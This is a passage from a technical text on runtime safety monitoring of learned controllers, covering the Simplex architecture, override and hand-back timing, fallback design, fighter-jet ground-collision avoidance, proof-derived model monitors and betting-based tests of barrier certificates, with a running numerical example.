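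All these proofs are about the equations given to the verifier. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), entrants must prove that a neural controller stabilises a drone moving in a vertical plane. To keep the problem tractable, the designers replaced the drone's dynamics with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilises the approximating network. It applies to the original dynamics only if somebody also bounds the approximation error and includes that bound in the conditions.

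In the running example, a verifier given only the nominal model would certify the entire constraint set. If it were also given the error bound, it would certify only up to 0.9, but the constants in that bound, 0.2 and 0.03, must come from the data and assumptions behind the fitted model.

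## Deciding when to override and what to fall back on

The fallback controller in the running example can hold any deviation up to 0.9, but a monitor that waits until the deviation reaches 0.9 acts too late. One more outward push from the learned controller could take the state to 1.5, where no controller can rule out failure. The monitor therefore needs a rule for taking over earlier and a fallback that still works when it does.

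### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches between an untrusted high-performance controller, which runs the system most of the time, and a trusted fallback controller. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed it to let factories and the military replace software while a system is running. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority output, which works badly for upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote the new version however good it is, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

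Sha and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that the controllers agree. A new controller may compute any output as long as the plant stays within stated limits. If the plant leaves those limits, the trusted controller takes over. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software, adding any bugs they wanted. The changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

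In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the general principle of "using simplicity to control complexity" with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can determine whether it is the correct one. But it is enough to check the state the command leads to, and to reject the command if a simple backup controller might be unable to stabilise the system from there. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight control software should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller, which uses control laws from the older, well-understood 747.

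In recent versions, the untrusted controller is a neural network. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the network under Linux in one virtual machine and put the sensors, actuators, monitor and fallback controller in another, so that a late, crashed or hacked network cannot disable the fallback. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, the monitor uses an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback provably recovers. They use a safety envelope where it is hard to write equations that cover every danger, as for the rover. The envelope can limit quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles.

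*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies the architecture to a delivery robot's path follower, which was trained by reinforcement learning and has to keep the robot within a metre of its path. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained to imitate another controller, with several fallback controllers to choose from. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, but it is a research agenda without experiments.

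### When the override has to come

Suppose the monitor measures x at the start of each step and decides which controller gets that step, without knowing what the learned controller will do. It has to allow for an outward push of 0.3 together with the worst error. From a positive x, the next deviation is then at most

1.1x + 0.3 + 0.2x + 0.03 = 1.3x + 0.33.

This must not exceed 0.9, so the override must come at x = 0.57/1.3 = 0.438. The learned controller may act in slightly less than half of the safe set.

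Delay shrinks the region in which the learned controller may act. If the override takes effect one step late, the learned controller can push twice, and the first push must leave the deviation at 0.438 or less. Solving 1.3x + 0.33 = 0.438 gives a maximum starting deviation of 0.083. With two steps of delay the limit is negative, so the learned controller may not act in any state. Even from the operating point, three outward pushes can take the deviation to 0.33, 0.76 and then 1.32. In general, the limit on the starting deviation for n pushes is 2/1.3ⁿ − 1.1.

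| Delay | Outward pushes to allow for | Override at \|x\| = | Override if each step is a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.438 | 0.84 |
| one step | 2 | 0.083 | 0.79 |
| two steps | 3 | no safe state | 0.73 |

In the last column, the growth, inputs and error per step shrink to match the shorter step, and the delay is one or two of these short steps. Delays of this size are realistic. Sha and colleagues also built a version with three computers that monitor each other, and proved that it removes a faulty controller within two sampling periods after the violation becomes detectable. This guarantee would be useless if the sampling period were one full step of the running example, but at a tenth of a step it would leave most of the safe set available.

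Another remedy is to limit what the untrusted controller can do. If the hardware caps its outward push at 0.1, the thresholds become 0.59 with no delay, 0.36 with a one-step delay and 0.17 with a two-step delay. The cap somewhat reduces performance near the operating point, where strong pushes would have been harmless.

A monitor that receives the proposed input before it reaches the actuator can permit more, because it need not allow for the worst proposal. For positive x, it can accept any input up to 0.87 − 1.3x. At x = 0.6 this permits an outward push of up to 0.09. At 0.67 the limit is zero, and beyond that the learned controller may keep control only if it steers inwards strongly enough. At 0.9 only the full correction of −0.3 is acceptable. These thresholds assume that the monitor measures x exactly, and sensor error lowers them.

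### Checking one step or a whole recovery

The rule above predicts one step and compares the result with a safe set that engineers have computed in advance. When that set is too hard to compute, the monitor can simulate the fallback controller instead. In the method Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor predicts the state that the proposed input would produce, then simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the input if the simulated recovery avoids failure and ends in a backup set, a smaller region already known to be safe.

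Suppose the engineers in the running example have proved only that the fallback can hold deviations up to 0.5. The table shows how simulating the recovery with the worst error at each step extends the region the monitor can use.

| Steps of recovery simulated | Largest next deviation the monitor can accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

A longer horizon gives the learned controller more freedom, but each added step helps less and takes more computation. Hobbs and colleagues see the choice as a trade-off between work done in advance and work done during operation, since a larger backup set allows a shorter simulation. Simulation is also easier to adapt to changing surroundings, because the engineer only has to update its parameters instead of recomputing a whole region. However, longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

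Leaving the error out of the simulation defeats its purpose. On the nominal model, the fallback reduces a deviation of 1.5 to below 0.5 in six steps, so the monitor would accept a starting deviation of 1.5. In the worst case, the real system starting from that same deviation fails at the third step.

Some monitors instead predict the set of states that the untrusted controller could reach. Jäger and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, object that enclosing these sets in simple shapes adds excess that makes the monitor override too early, and that the calculation may not finish within the control period. Their monitor only has to look up regions certified in advance. A decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, which is under a tenth of the control period. The calculation of delay has to use the worst case, which is almost 150 times the average.

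Their tests also show why a prediction horizon that is long enough for the model may not be long enough for the robot. In a simulation that used the same equations as the certificate, predicting one step ahead kept the robot safe. For a more realistic simulator with unmodelled dynamics, they had to find the necessary horizon by experiment, and trials on the physical robot then gave a similar value.

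### Replacing the input or correcting it

When the monitor rejects a proposed input, it can either substitute the fallback's input or change the proposal as little as possible. The second method, which Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, searches for the permitted input closest to the proposed one. At x = 0.6, it changes a proposal of 0.3 to 0.09, whereas a Simplex switch would apply the fallback's input of −0.3.

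The difference between switching and minimal correction is clearest when the learned controller gets stuck at a full outward push. Suppose the nominal model is exact, but the monitor still allows for the worst error, and the switch returns control as soon as a proposal passes the check. With switching, the input keeps jumping between 0.3 and −0.3, and x swings between about 0.2 and 0.75. This jumping, called chatter, can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant. With minimal correction, the system settles at x = 0.725 with a steady inward push of 0.07.

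Hobbs and colleagues write that minimal correction eliminates chatter, but the 2026 paper by Jäger and colleagues lists chatter as a drawback of the method, because small fluctuations near the edge can switch the constraint on and off. Hobbs and colleagues are right in the running example, because the corrected input changes smoothly with x and a fluctuation of 0.01 moves it by only 0.013. This may not hold when several constraints require corrections in different directions. The search can then also fail to find any permitted input, and for some nonlinear systems nobody can guarantee that it finishes in time.

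Minimal correction also leaves no margin beyond the error bound. At x = 0.6, after a correction to 0.09, any error above the bound of 0.15 can carry the state out of the safe set. After a full switch to −0.3, leaving the safe set would take an error of 0.54. Minimal correction therefore suits a system that has a trustworthy error bound and for which interruptions are highly disruptive, while switching is better if the bound is in doubt.

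Blending, a compromise between the two, takes a weighted average of both controllers' inputs and shifts the weight towards the fallback near the edge. The inputs change smoothly, but two reasonable commands can cancel out. At x = 0.7, equal weights on 0.3 and −0.3 give an input of zero, and the worst-case next deviation is 0.94, which is outside the safe set, so the designer has to prove that the blended controller is itself safe.

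### When to hand control back

The simplest rule, called an unlatched design, returns control as soon as the monitor would accept the learned controller's proposal again. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as a set time, a particular state or approval from a human operator.

Rapid switching can be dangerous even when both controllers are stable. For example, suppose a system has two state variables, p and q. Controller A moves the state (p, q) to (2q, 0), and controller B moves it to (0, 2p). Either controller alone brings every state to zero in two steps. But if they alternate, starting with B, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps doubling. If each controller instead kept control for at least two steps, the state would reach zero before the first switch.

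A minimum period of this kind is called a dwell time, and Jäger and colleagues use one in their 2025 design. The 2026 version uses the state instead, returning control once a Lyapunov function has fallen to a chosen fraction of its value at the edge of a core region. Because that function accounts for switching inside the region, no waiting time is necessary. The gap between the level that triggers the override and the level that ends it is called hysteresis.

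Neither rule fixes a permanently broken controller. If the monitor in the running example returns control only below |x| = 0.3 and the learned controller is still stuck at 0.3, control passes back and forth between it and the fallback indefinitely. A sensible design would also count overrides and, after too many, keep the fallback in charge until somebody finds the fault.

Recovery time depends heavily on the size of the deviation at override. With the worst error at every step, the fallback needs ten steps to bring a deviation of 0.85 below 0.3. From exactly 0.9, it can hold the state but cannot guarantee any recovery. If the system must be back in service within a stated time, the designer therefore has to set the override to trigger earlier than safety alone requires.

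### What the fallback controller must do

The thresholds all depend on the fallback, so they are wrong if it is weaker than its designers thought. This is also a reason to train a language model's guardrail together with its recovery policy. Sha lists three conditions: faults in the untrusted software must not corrupt the fallback, it must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the design allows for. The two virtual machines of Nesti and colleagues mainly help meet the first two conditions. Communication between the machines adds delay, which the designers have to measure and account for.

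The fallback also needs an error bound that covers the situations in which it will take over, often after something has broken. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well, but that a physical failure can change the dynamics so much that the original design no longer works. If a damaged actuator in the running example delivers half the correction, 0.15 instead of 0.3, the fallback can hold deviations only up to 0.4, but a monitor with the old threshold would still let the state reach 0.9. Jäger and colleagues (2025) add that the decision module has to account for the assumptions behind the fallback's proof, such as a linear approximation that holds only for small deviations, and switch before those assumptions fail.

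An override also needs a safe state to fall back on. For a car or a helicopter, this may be a standstill, but an unstable system can't be made safe by switching it off. In the running example, the system can drift from the operating point to failure in twelve steps if it receives no input. Aeroplanes cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues describe backup sets made of repeating paths, such as circles in which an aircraft can loiter. A spacecraft near another one can coast around it on an ellipse without using fuel, which matters because running out of fuel is itself a violation.

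A loitering aircraft must eventually land, and Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, can land one without a pilot. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which was successful. One success is encouraging but provides very little evidence about the failure rate, and many other fallbacks that seldom run will have the same problem.

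A monitor can use a fallback planner that nobody has verified. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a complex planner can propose a recovery path at each step, which the monitor then checks. If a new proposal fails the check, the system follows the last path that passed. The model used for checking must then be verified instead of the planner. The system also needs feedback while it follows the stored path, because replaying a fixed list of inputs would let model error accumulate.

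Several fallbacks can cover more states than one. In the 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues, the learned controller may act as long as at least one candidate fallback can recover from the predicted state. Fallbacks that guard against different dangers can conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, a modular system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary while doing so. Hobbs and colleagues note that an integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost much more and take much longer to develop.

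### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, is a Simplex design with a human as the untrusted controller. It continuously predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. When the path reaches the buffer, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. The prediction starts from the aircraft's present motion and doesn't depend on what the pilot intends.

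In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro traces the system to the 1980s. It worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data did not account for flying hours. After correcting for this, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical failure. By the autumn of 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were independent and representative, they suggest a failure rate below about one in 560, which is good evidence but far from aviation's one-in-a-billion standard.

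The requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, and that one pilot expected pilots to switch the system off after a single false recovery. A false alarm could therefore end all later protection as well as interrupt a mission. In a lift, by contrast, a door that reopens unnecessarily does almost no harm, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid missing a person in the doorway.

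Under the first rule, the system must not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With faulty navigation data, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These exclusions leave some flights unprotected because the fallback might do harm in those conditions. The first rule also lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, and the second lets the pilot reduce the buffers for low flying or turn the system off. These powers are reasonable for a pilot who is usually right, but a learned controller should not have them, because Sha's first condition requires that the controller be unable to interfere with the fallback.

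The designers also had to decide how early a recovery could begin without annoying pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable waiting. From the results, engineers set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The F-16 in the 2016 incident was losing at least 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 1,350 feet. All the allowances for errors in the map, the position and the aircraft's response have to fit within that distance, or the recovery will begin too early.

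The published counts of aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* gives 11 pilots in F-16s and one in an F-22, saved in June 2020. These totals are probably several years out of date. They also omit crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries nobody needed, so they cannot establish its reliability. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which make up three quarters of F-16 fatalities.

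According to Popular Science, all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two thirds of its F-16s carry the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes further expansion and upgrades on the F-16. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would also install the system on its jets.

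## Checking in operation that the model still holds

The input check from the previous section approves an action if no error within the bound can carry the system out of the safe set. If the bound no longer holds, the check can approve an action that leads to failure. Whether the model behind the guarantee is still right is therefore a separate question from whether the system is near danger.

Whether the system is near the edge of the safe set and whether the model still holds are separate questions. If the vehicle in the running example is at x = 0.89 and every residual has been small, it is close to the edge but the guarantee is intact. If it is at x = 0.2 and the last residual was three times the allowed size, it is near the middle of its lane, but we no longer know which deviations the fallback controller can correct.

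### The residual test

Suppose x is 0.4 and the controller applies u = −0.1. The model predicts 0.44 − 0.1 = 0.34, and the error bound at 0.4 is 0.11, so the next state should lie between 0.23 and 0.45. If the monitor observes 0.55, the residual is 0.21, almost twice the bound. A worst-case bound must cover every error, so a single violation refutes it, provided the sensor is accurate.

The residual does not show what has changed, and the largest deviation the fallback can still hold depends on the cause. If the cause is a heavier load, the growth factor must be at least 1.55, since noise explains no more than 0.03 of the residual. The fallback can then hold deviations of at most 0.49, and the vehicle, at 0.55, is already beyond that. If a crosswind has raised the constant part of the error from 0.03 to 0.13, the limit is 0.57 and the vehicle is just inside it. In either case, the monitor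 should hand over to the fallback at once, even though the deviation is well within the old limit of 0.9.

A passed test proves much less. The milder load from the section on fitting a model raises the growth factor to 1.35. This adds an error of 0.25|x|, which on its own exceeds the bound only beyond |x| = 0.6. With the usual noise of up to 0.03, the fallback can hold this vehicle up to 0.77, but the vehicle can jump past that point in one step, before the test gives any warning. At x = 0.55, the input check accepts an outward push of 0.155, because the worst case under the old bound is exactly 0.90. With this load and outward noise, the next state is 0.93. The test then detects the fault, because the residual is 0.17 and the bound allows only 0.14. If the errors stay as bad, the vehicle still fails seven steps later despite full correction.

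Residuals can trend toward the bound while each one still passes. Under this load and without noise, they would be 0.05 at x = 0.2, 0.075 at 0.3 and 0.10 at 0.4. All three are within the bound, but they lie on a line that crosses it at x = 0.6. A monitor that checks only whether each residual passes will miss this trend.

### Deriving the checks from a proof

An engineer can write the residual test by hand for a system with one state variable. A system with several variables, different modes and variable timing has many more conditions to check, and it is easy to leave one out. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a theorem prover to derive the checks from a model that engineers have already proved safe.

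Their example is a water tank. A controller measures the level x and sets the flow f, at least once every ε seconds, and the level then changes at the rate f. To prevent an overflow, f may be at most (m − x)/ε, where m is the capacity. The derived check compares two successive measurements, x and x⁺, taken t seconds apart:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + ft,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9 and ε is 2 seconds. The controller may then let in at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.5 but a faulty valve lets in 0.8, the level after one second is 9.8 instead of 9.5, and the equation for x⁺ fails. A monitor that checked only for overflow would react a quarter of a second later, too late to prevent it, so Mitsch and Platzer reject that monitor. They also reject monitoring the invariant from the safety proof, because once the system has left the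 invariant, the proof no longer guarantees that the controller can keep it safe.

Two measurements fit the model if and only if some run of the model leads from the first to the second. The prover's logic can express this as a formula, but the formula is hard to evaluate in real time because it contains differential equations and free choices. The prover therefore derives the check by replacing the formula, step by step, with an arithmetic condition that implies it. Any transition that passes the check certainly fits the model, but the check may also reject transitions that fit.

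The theorem then guarantees that every measured state is safe if the system starts in a state the safety proof covers and every transition passes the check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes the second state of each pair as inheriting the safety proof. The system therefore cannot reach an unsafe measured state without failing a check, but the check may fail only as the accident happens.

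Mitsch and Platzer therefore derive two more monitors. A controller monitor checks each proposed input against the choices the verified model allows, and replaces any input that is not allowed. A prediction monitor checks every outcome possible within an assumed limit on the model error, and switches to the fallback if any of them is unsafe. If the last input passed the prediction monitor, the system is still safe when the model monitor detects that the model no longer fits. In the running example, the residual test is the model monitor, and the input check already performs the functions of the other two.

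The guarantee assumes a limit on how far the real system can differ from the model. Mitsch and Platzer state that without this limit, no safety guarantee would be possible, only a best effort. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes violations as detected early enough to be recoverable in the model. That does not guarantee the real system can recover, because a violation is evidence that it does not behave like the model.

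A check can also be too strict. No real tank satisfies x⁺ = x + ft exactly, so the engineer has to build some slack into the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a bouncing ball, modeled as losing no energy. The proof shows that the ball stays between the ground and its starting height, and the derived check requires height and speed to balance exactly. Every real ball fails that check at its first bounce because it loses some speed. But it also bounces lower than the model predicts, so it still stays between the ground and its starting height. A system that fails a check may therefore still be safe, even though the proof no longer applies to it.

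Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, derive a controller monitor for a robot that must not be moving when it meets an obstacle. The robot may always brake. It may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest obstacle exceeds

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)),

where v is its speed, A and b are its greatest acceleration and braking, ε is the longest time between decisions, and V is the assumed top speed of any obstacle. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with A = b = 1, V = 1 and ε = 0.05, the distance is 1.70 metres. If something approaches at 2 metres per second, the robot needs 2.80 metres, so the distance rule alone would permit unsafe acceleration. The monitor also checks the measured speed of obstacles against V, and a violation stops the robot. This part of the model describes the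 robot's surroundings, so a residual test on the robot's own motion would miss the problem.

These formulas use exact real numbers, which a processor cannot handle quickly. Platzer describes a further tool, VeriPhy, that turns the formulas into machine code through a chain of proofs. This removes programming errors from the monitor, but the assumed limit on the model error still has to come from data or physics.

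### Overriding earlier when confidence falls

Fisac and colleagues' monitor responds before its bound on the model error fails. It estimates the error at each state with a Gaussian process, updates the estimate with new measurements, and derives the bound from it. When errors are small, the safe set can grow. When surprising errors reduce confidence in the bound, the safe controller takes over, even if the system is still in the interior of the safe set.

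The running example shows how one measurement changes the error estimates at other states. Suppose that, before any data, the error at each state has mean zero and standard deviation 0.07. Let the correlation between the errors at two states be exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between them, and let the measurement noise have standard deviation 0.015. The monitor then observes the residual of 0.21 at x = 0.4.

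| State | Allowed error | Confidence in the bound before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 88% | about 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 98% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 99.7% | 94% |
| −0.7 | 0.17 | 98% | 98% |

A monitor that requires 95 per cent confidence would now override on the positive side of the lane. But confidence recovers to 94 per cent at x = 0.9 because the assumed correlation fades with distance, not because of any data. If the true cause is a heavier load, the error keeps growing with x and reaches about 0.41 there, nearly twice the bound. As with the error bands calculated in advance, the engineer's choice of kernel determines the monitor's estimates for unvisited states.

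The monitor also has to act before the margin disappears, because the system keeps moving between checks. In the continuous version of the running example, x can change by at most 0.6 per unit of time inside the safe set. Suppose the true error and the bound can each change by at most 0.2 per unit of x. The margin between them can then shrink by at most 0.4 per unit of x, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 per unit of time. If the error at x = 0.4 is 0.05, the margin is 0.06, and by the rule from the first section the bound is guaranteed to hold for another 0.06/0.24 = 0.25 units of time. If the error is 0.10, the guaranteed time is about 0.04.

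In the quadrotor experiment from the first section, the drone learned a suitable controller without crashing. When the experimenters turned on the fan, the monitor detected that the measurements did not fit the bound, and the drone retreated from the disturbed region. Without this check, the drone could hit the ground. The comparison shows that the check can prevent a crash that a fixed bound does not, but it does not show how often the check would succeed. Fisac and colleagues also acknowledge that Gaussian processes, like the reachability calculation, scale poorly with the number of state variables.

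### Testing a certificate by betting against it

One violation refutes a worst-case bound, but a probabilistic bound allows some violations. If 1 per cent of residuals may exceed the bound, the probability of two violations in ten independent steps is only 0.4 per cent. A monitor that treats two violations as evidence of a change would still raise about four false alarms, on average, in a thousand such stretches. If the monitor checks the data after every step, it needs a test that remains valid however many times it is applied.

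Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, describe such a test. They apply it to a stochastic barrier certificate B, the function described earlier that is at least 1 at every failed state and does not rise on average. If B is valid, the probability of ever failing from x₀ is at most B(x₀). When B is a network trained on samples, or when the system has changed since, B may in fact rise on average. The hypothesis under test is that it does not:

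average of B(x(t+1)), given everything observed up to time t, ≤ B(x(t)).

The test works like a repeated bet that B will rise, with a starting stake of M = 1. Before each step, the monitor chooses a number λ ≥ 0 using only past data. It then observes the change δ = B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t)) and multiplies M by 1 + λδ. If the hypothesis is true, δ is at most zero on average, so the factor is at most 1 on average, and no choice of λ can make M grow in the long run. The monitor keeps λ at or below 1/B(x(t)). Since B is never negative, it can fall by at most its present value, so this cap prevents M from becoming negative.

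If a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). With α = 0.05, the monitor raises the alarm when M reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm during the whole run is at most 5 per cent. This guarantee holds without a model of the dynamics or calibration runs, and the time at which the monitor checks M does not have to be fixed in advance.

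The choice of λ affects only how quickly the test detects a bad certificate. The simplest choice is λ = 1/B at every step, which makes M equal to B(t)/B(0). Cao and colleagues call this direct monitoring. Their adaptive rule sets λ to the sum of recent changes in B divided by the sum of their squares, giving less weight to older changes, and applies the cap. When recent changes add up to a fall, λ is zero, so no evidence is lost while B is falling and it still counts if B rises later.

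A patience factor a replaces the threshold 1/α with a^(K−t)/α at step t of a K-step run. With a above 1, early alarms need stronger evidence, which protects against brief disturbances at the start. If a^K is about 55, a setting the paper uses, the threshold falls from about 1,090 to 20, and the false-alarm limit remains 5 per cent. With a below 1, early alarms need less evidence, but the false-alarm limit rises. If a^K is 1/e, the threshold starts at about 7.4 and the limit is 13.6 per cent. Cao and colleagues prove that this increase is unavoidable, because any fixed schedule that drops below 1/α at some step can exceed the 5 per cent limit for some valid certificate.

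### What the tests found

Cao and colleagues simulated three benchmark systems. System 1 has one state variable and the valid certificate B = x². System 2 is a two-variable oscillator with a valid polynomial certificate. They also tested this system with an added push from step 100 that makes the certificate invalid. System 3 is another oscillator, with a neural controller and a neural certificate that is invalid from the start. For each system they ran 1,000 simulations of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The table gives the results for α = 0.05 and a = 1.

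| System | Certificate | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5%: adaptive / direct | Highest alarm rate from any starting state: adaptive / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valid | 0% / 0% | 0.9% / 4.8% |
| 2 | valid | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 2 with push | invalid | 82.1% / 18.1% | 92.0% / 100% |
| 3 | invalid | 79.0% / 24.0% | 96.3% / 69.4% |

The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit, and the adaptive rule detected trouble from far more starting states. With the patient threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs on each system with an invalid certificate. The third column does not show this detection rate. The monitor was also slow. On System 3 the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and with a limit of 100 steps the monitor raised no alarms.

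The two invalid cases show that whether the model still holds and whether the system is in danger can be very different questions. On System 2 with the push, no run left the permitted set, although the alarms correctly indicated that the certificate no longer held. On System 3, 42.9 per cent of runs left the permitted set. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7 per cent, so more than half of the failures still happened.

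The last test, with α = 0.1, used π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the policy controlled an arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. Cao and colleagues trained one certificate per task on 20 fault-free runs, then injected six faults. Three rotated the movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, one combined the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone for small commands, and two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. A run failed if the arm left a box around the workspace, and an alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes. Ten starting states for each task and fault gave 180 faulty runs, and 83 of them left the box when nothing stopped them.

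| Threshold over the run | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs that left the box, with the stop |
|---|---|---|
| rises from about 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 of 180 |
| constant at 10 | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| falls from about 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 of 180 |

The impatient setting prevented about three quarters of the failures. It had little effect on task completion here, since only 12 faulty runs completed their task without the stop and 10 did with it. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 fault-free runs under any setting, though 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly one in ten. The computation took 0.43 milliseconds per step. In most of the exits that the stop failed to prevent, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

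The task was easier than many real ones in two ways. The certificate used 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate. A robot arm can also stand still safely, whereas the vehicle in the running example would drift to failure after stopping.

### Why a run can fail without an alarm

On a path where B rises at every step, the cap on λ limits the evidence. Each factor 1 + λδ is at most 1 + δ/B(t), which equals B(t+1)/B(t). The intermediate values cancel when these ratios are multiplied, so M cannot exceed B(t)/B(0). If the run starts at B = 0.1, M is at most 10 when B reaches 1. With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the system can fail without an alarm. On paths where B sometimes falls, the adaptive rule can raise M above B(t)/B(0) by not betting during the falls.

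This is consistent with the certificate. A starting value of 0.1 limits the chance of failure to 10 per cent, so one run in ten can fail even when the certificate is valid. If the monitor raised an alarm on every failing run, its false-alarm rate could be 10 per cent, twice the permitted limit, α. Cao and colleagues say that the monitor tests the certificate and does not predict failure. A designer who wants an alarm on a steadily rising path needs a starting value well below α, or a separate check on how close the system is to danger.

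A test with a more specific hypothesis can react sooner. The certificate in the running example assumed that a fair coin decides whether each error points outward or inward, and B is 0.1 at x = 1.01. If a steady crosswind makes every error point outward, the vehicle fails at the ninth step with M still below 11. If the monitor instead bets on the coin, staking everything on "outward" at each step, M doubles every time and reaches 32 after five steps, and the alarm sounds at x = 1.31. But this alarm is evidence that the coin is unfair, which doesn't by itself make the certificate invalid. The certificate would still be valid if errors pointed outward 60 per cent of the time.

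The false-alarm guarantee also applies to each run separately. At α = 0.05, a fleet that completes 1,000 runs a day could have 50 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in those 1,000 runs at 5 per cent, the designer could set the threshold for each run at 20,000. On a steadily rising path, the monitor could then raise an alarm before failure only if B started below 0.00005.

### Verifying a neural certificate along the way

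The betting test checks a certificate using only data from what has already happened. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate where the system could soon go. Proving a neural certificate before operation means covering its whole boundary, most of which the system will never approach. At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time, given limits on the inputs. If the region contains a failed state, the monitor finds the nearby part of the certificate's boundary and verifies the certificate's conditions there. If verification fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

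The method needs no access to the controller. Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time that the fallback needs. If every check looks ahead by 2ε + h and finishes within ε, a positive result guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the system's path for at least the next h.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and an observation every 0.1 seconds. A tool that verifies certificates in advance needed 50 seconds for the smallest network and had not finished after two hours for one with 8 layers of 16 neurons. The monitor found violations in that larger network during operation, flagging 5 of 323 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead and 164 when it looked 200 steps ahead. The average computation time stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, but the theorem requires every check to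 finish in time, which an average does not establish. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks take longer near the boundary, where the monitor must verify more pieces of the network, and that a system already close to the boundary may leave too little time for the fallback.

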